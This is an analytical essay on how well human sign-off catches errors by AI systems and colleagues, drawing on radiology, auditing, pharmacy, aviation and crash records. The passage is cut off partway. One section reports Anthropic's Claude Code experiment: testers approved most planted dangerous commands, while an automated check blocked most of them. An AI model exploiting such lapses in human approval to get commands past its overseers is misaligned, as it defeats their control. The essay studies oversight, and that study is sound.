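Experts don't always favour the machine's answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers planted no errors. They compared each reading with the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

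The AI, an algorithm from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the clinical history did. The radiologists did use the estimates, moving their own about 18% closer to the AI's. Their readings improved when the AI's estimates were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent evidence although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds of disease and raises them to 4 to 1 after seeing a shadow on the image, and the AI reaches 4 to 1 from the same shadow. Treating the two judgements as independent would give combined odds of 16 to 1 (94%), but because both rest entirely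 on that shadow, the odds should stay at 4 to 1 (80%). In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight only reduces how much it helps, while counting the same evidence twice can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without the AI.

The researchers conclude that a hospital with radiologists like these should usually send a case to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. This is a problem for sign-off requirements, because a person who approves a machine's work normally sees its answer. The conclusion might change with practice. Participants saw only 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, and the researchers calculate that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine the AI's answer with their own judgment correctly.

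*Man versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla, 2022) describes an experiment in which auditors also gave AI too little weight. The auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's estimate of something hard to value. Those told that the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections to the client's accounts than those told that the same evidence came from a human specialist. The difference was larger when the client's estimate rested on relatively objective inputs. Here the machine was helping to check a human's work, so discounting its evidence left more of the client's error in place. The case was hypothetical, and in a real audit a partner or reviewer might have pressed for a larger correction.

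A trial with real patients produced similar evidence. In Stockholm, an AI system read mammograms from about 55,000 women alongside two radiologists, and clinicians then decided whom to call back. DOTmed reported that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

The results may conflict because people rely on a machine when it saves them the trouble of looking, but doubt it when it contradicts a judgement that they or a colleague have already made. This would explain why the Nottingham readers missed cancers the AI had not marked but were not misled by its false alarms. It does not explain why the pilots obeyed a false fire warning, although a fire in flight leaves little time for doubt. For sign-off, the tendency to rely on the machine is more worrying, because a signer with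 a long queue usually sees the machine's answer before forming a view.

### Programmers and a dangerous command

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to AI research. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In a newer setting called auto mode, an automated check reviews the commands instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two settings using 1,053 paid testers.

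The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

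| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had required both the check and the tester to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of the check's 937, raising the share stopped by about half a percentage point. If the testers' failures had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, but they caught only six. They were apparently even worse than usual at spotting the commands the check missed, which are the ones a second reviewer is there to find.

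Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue or habit, but it may instead reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random, so those who worked through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

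Anthropic sells the product and published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the testers doing poorly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people whose own files are at risk might read commands more closely, though people at work also have deadlines and may trust a tool they use every day. Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands the testers and the check each blocked during the experiment. Those figures matter because a useless check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

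Even so, these problems would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. But the experiment gives little reason to think such a review would catch much if it were one more approval request in a long session.

### What raises the catch rate

Telling people to check has not worked well. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka assigned 144 students to fly alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about the two kinds of error that automated aids encourage. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions.

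Neither the "Verify" prompt nor an instruction to verify had a measurable effect. Adding a second person didn't help either, even though both crew members were responsible for watching the instruments. This may be because the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do, and because people tend to put in less effort when they share a task. Pairs of students are a poor substitute for trained airline crews, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second signer will catch what the first one missed.

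Students who were taught about these errors followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training and 55% after being told that they must verify. The teaching did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. A signer with similar training might get better at questioning a machine's proposals but still miss its omissions.

The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable makes them catch more mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant difference when they told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots tend to feel accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer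 errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Having to justify their accuracy gives students a reason to check. Cigna's doctors also had to answer for their performance, but they were scored in a way that rewarded speed.

Many experts recommend forming a judgement before looking at the machine's answer. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. This advice has some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people recommendations from a simulated AI about the ingredients of meals. One version made them decide before seeing the recommendation, and others made them wait or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations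 did, but people liked them less. The participants weren't experts and had little at stake. In one part of Agarwal's experiment, radiologists also read each case alone before seeing the AI's estimate, but the researchers used that order to check their method and did not test whether it helps people catch errors.

Reading first also removes much of the saving that led the employer to buy the machine. If the signer has to do the whole task before opening the machine's answer, the process can go no faster than the signer. An organisation could limit the delay by requiring an independent reading for only a random sample of items, but the rest would get less protection.

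Training experiments support practice with seeded errors, but there is not yet evidence from ordinary work. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The practice probably has to be varied. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures in the study no better than other pilots, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few faults.

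Planting errors during everyday work might also help by making errors less rare. People searching for something rare miss it more often, as the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Around 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have breast cancer. If a machine correctly cleared half of the women, the rate among the rest would still be only 0.8%. Adding 20 planted cancers to 1,000 ordinary cases would raise the rate from 0.4% to about 2.4%. None of the experiments described here tested whether this makes signers catch more of the machine's real mistakes, and signers would have to spend time on the planted cases.

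Giving each signer fewer items is the most obvious remedy, but none of these researchers compared people assigned lighter and heavier loads. The best evidence for it is that testers performed worse as a Claude Code session went on. Users of that tool also reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which may mean they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. But even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so with a shorter queue they would still have approved most of them.

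## Before-and-after studies: what changed when a check was added or removed

Planted errors show whether a signer would catch a mistake. An employer deciding whether to keep the signer also needs to know how many more mistakes would do harm without one. That number depends on how often the machine errs and on what else might catch the error later. Measuring it requires adding or removing a check and comparing the results, as researchers have done in breast screening, hospital pharmacies, auditing and colonoscopy.

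### The second radiologist in Swedish breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI software to select which mammograms two radiologists would read. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the roughly 7% of examinations that scored 10, and one read nearly all the others.

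The radiologists also used the software as an aid. They could see its risk score from the start, but were told to turn on its marks around suspicious spots only after reading the images themselves. This partly follows the advice to form a judgement before looking at the machine's answer.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted interval cancers, cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew later.

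| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed.

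The higher share of cancers found is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the interval rates imply that only about 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Chance may account for part of that gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers were ones that the next screening would have found, or that would never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues have some evidence against the second possibility, because most of the extra cancers were invasive and the number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not rise. The trial has not shown whether finding the extra cancers earlier saved lives.

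MASAI also changed two things at once, since it removed one radiologist and gave the other an AI system. No group of women had one radiologist without AI, or two radiologists with AI for every mammogram, so the trial can't show what the second radiologist contributed. It shows only that the software made up for the loss of the second radiologist on most mammograms. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading. Most of the 16 were experienced, and they used one AI product in a country that calls back few women, so the results might not carry over to other programmes.

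The remaining radiologist still made a real decision. The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them. Calling back every woman who scored 10 would have raised the recall rate in the AI group from 2.1% to 7.2% and swamped the clinics with false alarms. At least 3,380 of the 3,800 women with that score had no cancer detected at screening or in the follow-up period, so radiologists were right to overrule the software in most of these cases.

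One possible drawback is that radiologists with AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. They found 31, compared with 40 under standard reading. The difference could easily be chance, but it would also be expected if readers look less carefully where the AI has marked nothing, as they seemed to in the Nottingham experiment.

### Pharmacists and technicians

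Every mammogram in MASAI still had a qualified reader, but hospital pharmacies have tested whether the person who makes the final check needs to be a pharmacist. In many hospitals, technicians fill a drawer or cassette with each patient's medicines in single doses, and a pharmacist checks it before it goes to the ward. The work in these studies did not depend on AI, but the requirement for a pharmacist's check, like the mandates for engineers and physicians, is based on the assumption that a professional will catch errors that someone with less training would miss.

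Pharmacists at three large hospitals in Washington State checked the drawers from August to October 1991, and specially trained technicians took over from November to January. Investigators then rechecked a random sample from each period. *Accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in identifying dispensing errors* (1994) reports that the pharmacists missed 107 errors in 49,718 doses (2.2 per 1,000) and the technicians missed 50 in 55,470 (0.9 per 1,000). A larger share of the technicians' missed errors was potentially serious (32% against 25%), but the technicians still missed fewer such errors, about 16 compared with 27 for the pharmacists.

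The main weakness is that one group followed the other, so something besides the checker might have changed in November. Better filling of the drawers is not a convincing explanation for the gap. If fewer filling errors had caused it, the technicians would also have caught far fewer errors than the pharmacists did, but the two groups caught errors at about the same rate.

Ambrose, Saya and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication cassettes*, got a similar result at two hospitals in Los Angeles County, which needed a state waiver to run the study. They first measured the accuracy of 29 pharmacists, who averaged 99.52%. They then trained technicians and audited their checking, requiring 99.8% accuracy to qualify. The 39 technicians who completed the audits went on to average 99.89% in daily work. The pharmacists' error rate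 was about four times as high, and their average accuracy was below the level required of technicians.

The technicians had been trained for this one task and tested on it, and they knew they could fail. No group of pharmacists went through the same programme, so the study can't separate the effect of the profession from the effect of the training and audits, and it doesn't show that a pharmacist's education makes someone worse at checking drawers. Ensom and Tierney (2004), in *Expanded Technician Roles versus Patient Safety*, point to the training and audits. At their two Canadian hospitals, technicians had to have their work double-checked to qualify, continued to face audits, and had to requalify if they fell below the standard. Ensom and Tierney doubted that departments where pharmacists did the checking had similar controls. Both had a stake in the question, since their hospitals had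 long used technicians this way, but they could also cite a review of ten studies in which technicians and pharmacists had equivalent error rates.

In early 2004, technicians at a central pharmacy in Calgary prepared dialysis fluid with potassium chloride instead of sodium chloride. The bottles looked alike, the mistake passed four checks, and two patients died after receiving the fluid. Ensom and Tierney, writing in response, blamed labelling and procedures and argued against giving the final check back to pharmacists, though nobody can say whether a pharmacist would have noticed the mistake.

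Studies of ordinary accuracy could not have settled that question. If a type of mistake doesn't appear in a sample of n items, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 55,470 doses in the Washington sample, that is about one dose in 18,500. The three hospitals dispensed about 50,000 doses a month, so a type of fatal mistake missing from the sample could still have happened two or three times a month. The accuracy figures alone don't rule this out, although the hospitals would have noticed that many deaths.

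California's pharmacy board voted to let technicians do the checks after seeing interim results from one of the Los Angeles hospitals, according to Drug Topics' *California accepts 'tech-check-tech' in hospitals*. Part of the appeal was that pharmacists could spend more time on the wards, where other studies had found that they reduced medication errors and deaths. Comparisons of checking accuracy omit this benefit, so they probably understate the case for moving pharmacists there. Technicians confirmed only that the drawer matched the order, and pharmacists still judged whether the order was right for the patient.

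### Putting the audit partner's name on the report

For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, UK law required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally. Before that, the firm's name was enough. The partner already had to approve the audit, so the law added personal exposure to an existing sign-off.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies in the last year before the signature requirement and the first year after it. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they used indirect signs. Abnormal accruals fell. These are the part of a company's profit that is neither cash nor explained by a statistical model of ordinary business, and they tend to be larger when managers manipulate their results. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports, which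 state a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees rose. Comparisons with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe gave broadly similar results.

Posner's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reprints an extract from the study that suggests how a signature could do this. A partner who feels more accountable may have the team do more work, look for more persuasive evidence, or insist that the client correct an error. The higher fees are consistent with this explanation, though firms might also have charged more to cover a risk they thought they were taking on.

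The main problem is that the new law took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had good reason to be more cautious and many companies were in trouble. Comparing the UK with other countries removes the effect of the crisis only if the crisis affected auditors everywhere in the same way. Analysts' forecasts for UK companies also became more accurate relative to forecasts for companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, which gives the result some independent support.

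The United States adopted a weaker rule. The PCAOB first considered requiring a personal signature in 2009, but audit firms objected that it would increase partners' legal liability and make a team's work look like one person's. Since 2017, the PCAOB has instead required firms only to name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report appears in a company's filing.

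Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees both rose in the rule's first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, also found several improvements when they compared the same companies before and after the rule. Li had also worked on the British study. This time the researchers added two comparison groups: companies whose audit partner could already be identified from their annual meetings, and companies whose reports came out just before the rule took effect. If the rule had caused the improvements, they should have been larger among companies whose partners were newly named.

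The researchers found no significant difference on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, newly affected companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose about 4% relative to the first comparison group but not relative to the second. Most of the improvement in the simple comparison apparently would have happened without the change.

This study was large enough for its null result to be informative. Cunningham and colleagues put the British effect on abnormal accruals at a fall of 0.041. Their own American data, using the first comparison group, are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. That range excludes an effect even half as large as the British one.

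The act of signing may partly explain the difference. A British partner personally signs a document that investors read, while an American partner's name appears on a form that few people look up. The PCAOB argued in 2009 that signing has a psychological effect of its own. American partners also had less room to become more accountable, because they already faced PCAOB inspections, personal penalties and the risk of group lawsuits by shareholders.

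The Dutch evidence makes the first of these explanations less convincing. Dutch partners also had to sign their reports, and a 2014 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found no substantial change in audit quality. Signatures may work only where partners previously faced little pressure, or the British study may have picked up some effect of the crisis. With evidence from three countries, each with a different legal system, we can't tell which explanation is right.

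Naming partners may also take time to have an effect. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that when a US company had to correct its past accounts, the share prices of the same audit partner's other clients fell by 0.86 percentage points more than those of other companies the news affected. Investors evidently use the names, which gives partners a reason to protect their records. The first-year studies were too early to show whether partners have responded by doing better audits.

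### Polish endoscopists without their AI

In the remaining study, doctors kept their role and authority but gained help from software. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A doctor's skill at this is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software can now analyse the video and mark possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in colonoscopy and breast screening, which have both had randomised trials.

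Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with it and some without, depending on the date. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 after it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

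The researchers, who published the study in 2025, suspected that the doctors had come to depend on the software and lost some of their ability to search without it. This is plausible, and would be worrying for any sign-off, because a signer most needs unaided skill when the machine is wrong. But the study compared different patients before and after, and had no comparison group of doctors who went without the software throughout.

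When the same doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had managed alone a few months earlier. Trials elsewhere have found that such software raises detection, so it might have made up for a loss of unaided skill if nothing else had changed. Something else may have lowered detection in all the later examinations. The centres could have been seeing healthier patients, or the doctors could have been busier, since the study included 1,382 examinations from the three months after the change, counting those with AI, compared with 795 from the three months before. Three months may be long enough for experienced doctors to become less attentive, but it is a short time for them to lose a skill.

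If working with AI weakens people's unaided work, it could have affected MASAI too. The same Swedish radiologists read for both groups, rolling dice before each session to decide which group to read. Any harm to their unaided reading would have reduced the number of cancers found in the standard group and made AI look better than it was. There is little sign of this. Radiologists found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading among roughly the first 80,000 participants, and 5.0 over the whole trial. The AI group's rate rose from 6.1 to 6.4, which Hernström and colleagues think may reflect growing familiarity with the system.

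### Why some checks could go

The studies differ greatly in how well they can attribute a result to the change in the check.

| Change | Design and sample | Measured effect | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mammogram reader instead of two for most women, with AI | Randomised trial, 105,934 women | More cancers found, interval cancers no more than 18% higher, 44% fewer readings | Removed a reader and added AI at the same time |
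| Technicians instead of pharmacists, Washington State | Before and after, about 105,000 doses rechecked | Missed errors fell from 2.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 | No comparison hospitals |
| Technicians instead of pharmacists, Los Angeles County | Pharmacists first, then technicians; 29 and 39 people | Accuracy rose from 99.52% to 99.89% | Only the technicians had training and audits |
| Partner's signature, UK | Before and after, with foreign companies for comparison | Several signs of better audits, higher fees | Financial crisis |
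| Partner's name on a form, US | Before and after, with two US comparison groups | No clear change on eight of nine measures | Covers only the first year |
| AI added to colonoscopy, Poland | Before and after, 1,443 examinations without AI | Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Different patients, possibly busier doctors |

In Sweden, software took over part of the second radiologist's job, and in the pharmacies, technicians took over the whole of the pharmacist's final check. A person still looked at every item, and researchers measured how much the new arrangement missed. These results are good evidence that an organisation can change who checks, or reduce two human checks to one, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when it removes the last human check.

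The work in these places was also unusually easy to score. An investigator can recheck a drawer of pills the same day, and most missed breast cancers become apparent within a few years. Audits are harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to count misstated accounts, but companies announced corrections, on average, more than two years after the start of the misstated period, so they had to use indirect measures. An audit firm that cut back its partners' review would face the same delay and might believe for years that it had done no harm.

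The Polish study raises a problem even for places that track performance. Clinics normally measure how well the doctor and the software do together, and that figure can stay high while the doctor's own ability declines. The decline would show only when the software failed or someone switched it off. Occasionally testing signers without the software would reveal it, and would cost much less than a trial. One study with these weaknesses is not enough to show how common the problem is, or whether the skill comes back with practice.

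The evidence is weakest for rare errors. Reagan's panel could not tell in 1981 whether a third crew member prevented accidents, because there were too few accidents to compare. The MASAI researchers avoided this problem by deciding beforehand how large an increase they needed to rule out. They calculated that they would need 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in a cancer found in fewer than two women per 1,000. The number needed grows in proportion as the error gets rarer. A trial of the same precision for a mistake ten times less common would need about a million cases, more than most organisations could collect before they had to decide.

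## Accidents, lawsuits and disciplinary cases: what the signature meant when things went wrong

Mistakes too rare to measure in an experiment still turn up in accident reports and court records. Investigators often reconstruct what a signer looked at, what they could have noticed, and who was held responsible afterwards. But these files contain only failures. If engineers stop 99 dangerous designs out of 100, only the one they missed reaches a court, so the files can show how a sign-off fails but not how often.

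In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the human nearest to it, who had little control over what it did. She called this a "moral crumple zone", because the human shields the system and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. Her examples included the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. The idea is easy to apply too widely, because some of the people who are blamed could have stopped the error.

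### The Hyatt Regency walkways

In July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E., had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under Gillum, was in direct charge of the project.

The walkways hung one above the other on steel rods attached to the roof. In the original design each rod ran through both walkways, so the connections on the upper walkway had to support only that walkway. Havens, the steel fabricator, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper connections. Government investigators found that the original connections would have had 60% of the strength required by the building code, and that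 the ones actually built had 31%.

The design was therefore inadequate before anyone changed it. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections, but his drawings looked finished, and Havens assumed that G.C.E. had already done the engineering.

G.C.E. had several chances to find the mistake, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Gillum sealed the drawing without reviewing it or making sure somebody else had. Duncan approved the second set of rods and assured an architect they were safe, without doing the necessary calculations. When a G.C.E. technician checking Havens's drawings asked about the change, Duncan said it was "basically the same". The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, but nobody did one.

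The last chance came after the hotel's atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to recheck the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Missouri revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate. Gillum argued that he could not be responsible for drawings made by another company's employees, over whom he had no authority. The court disagreed and held him responsible for Duncan's errors as well as his own, because Missouri law makes an engineer who seals any plan responsible for the whole project unless he disclaims particular documents in writing.

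The licensing board also did not have to prove that any particular error caused the collapse. The engineers' offence was "conscious indifference to a professional duty", which they had committed by the time their design was built, whether or not the walkways ever fell. But the board acted only after they fell. A third walkway in the same atrium stayed up despite a high probability of failing during the building's life, and the board would probably never have heard of it without the collapse.

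### An engineer who sealed AI-assisted work

Under the Missouri law, it did not matter who had produced the drawings. NSPE's ethics board took a similar view of AI-produced work in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), an advisory opinion on an anonymous case in which nobody was hurt.

After losing the mentor who used to review drafts, an environmental engineer turned to AI for two jobs for the same client. One was a report on a groundwater contaminant. The engineer checked the AI's draft against journal articles, searched for copied phrases, made small changes and sealed it. The other was a set of plans for altering groundwater infrastructure. The engineer gave these only a cursory look, and the client noticed misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required.

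The board accepted the use of AI in both jobs. It considered the engineer's review of the report thorough enough to keep the document under the engineer's direction and control, as if an intern had written the first draft. But it found it unethical that the engineer had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and left out technical citations. It also found that the engineer had not maintained responsible charge of the plans before sealing them. The board held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and that an engineer should set the constraints and challenge the results.

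The opinion is less clear about how early the engineer has to be involved. For the report, this engineer came close to only reviewing a finished draft, which NSPE does not normally accept as responsible charge. The board may have been satisfied because the engineer supplied the data and refined the prompts. The board was also inconsistent about disclosure. It wrote in its discussion that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure, but concluded that the engineer did not have to tell the client unless the contract required it.

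### Air France 447

Airlines keep pilots partly to take over when the automation shuts off. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable and keep the aircraft steady by hand. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

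The French accident investigators, the BEA, found in a simulation that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in height, if the pilot flying had not touched the controls. Instead he pulled the nose up, and within a minute the aircraft had climbed into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. By then the speed readings were mostly correct again, since none had been wrong for much more than a minute.

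The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) also explains why the pilots' task was harder than it sounds. The cockpit displayed no message that the measured airspeeds disagreed. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still stalling. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

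Unusually for a case file, the report also covers flights that ended safely. The BEA studied 13 similar losses of airspeed readings on A330s and the related A340s. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the records show no crew applying the official procedure, but all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits because the pilots concentrated on holding a steady attitude or descended. Keeping pilots for rare emergencies helped on these flights, though not in the way the manufacturer and regulators had planned. A failure rate can't be calculated from one crash and these 13 recoveries, because the BEA left out other known events for lack of data.

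The pilots died in the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, and French courts spent 17 years on the question of who else was to blame. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal court sent both companies to trial. The trial court acquitted them in 2023, finding that they had been imprudent but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed the acquittal, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

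The court's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults behind the verdict. Airbus had underestimated how serious the loss of airspeed was, had been slow to tell airlines about it, and had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall. Air France had not trained its crews for the situation and had failed to act on reports from pilots who had the same problem in 2008 and 2009. The court expressly rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident.

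It went further and called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). As a description of the causes, that is hard to reconcile with the 13 other flights, four of them Air France's own, whose crews coped. The companies' failings made a crash more likely, but the pilots' actions still mattered.

The verdict may not be final, because both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the prosecutors' own position at the first trial. At the second trial, however, prosecutors asked for the maximum fine. That fine is a few minutes' revenue for either company, but a representative of the victims' families said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter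 Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

### Uber's test car in Tempe

The safety operator of a self-driving test car has a job similar to that of a pilot with the autopilot on, but gets about three weeks of training. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake.

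The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake hard once a crash was imminent, and relied on the operator to do that. Nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg at any point, but Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up only about a second before the crash. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the software detected her, and a driver at 45 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop in roughly 200 feet. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

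Uber had made an inattentive operator more likely and more dangerous. It disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Managers could watch video of the operators but seldom did unless someone had reported a problem. In about ten months, these video reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos. She had completed the same route 73 times, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

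The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there and the state's weak oversight as contributing factors. In 2019, a prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and advised the police to investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. Vasquez was later charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

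Vasquez's lawyers gave a different account, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023). They said she had been looking at the messaging app Uber's employees used for work while the show played on her own phone, and that the company should share the blame. If they were right, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would have contributed more to her distraction.

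### Foreclosure affidavits

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. Judges often decided these cases without a trial, relying on an affidavit from an employee of the company managing the loan. The employee swore that they knew from the company's records what the borrower owed. After the housing market collapsed in 2007 and 2008, law firms prepared these affidavits in bulk and sent them to small teams of employees to sign.

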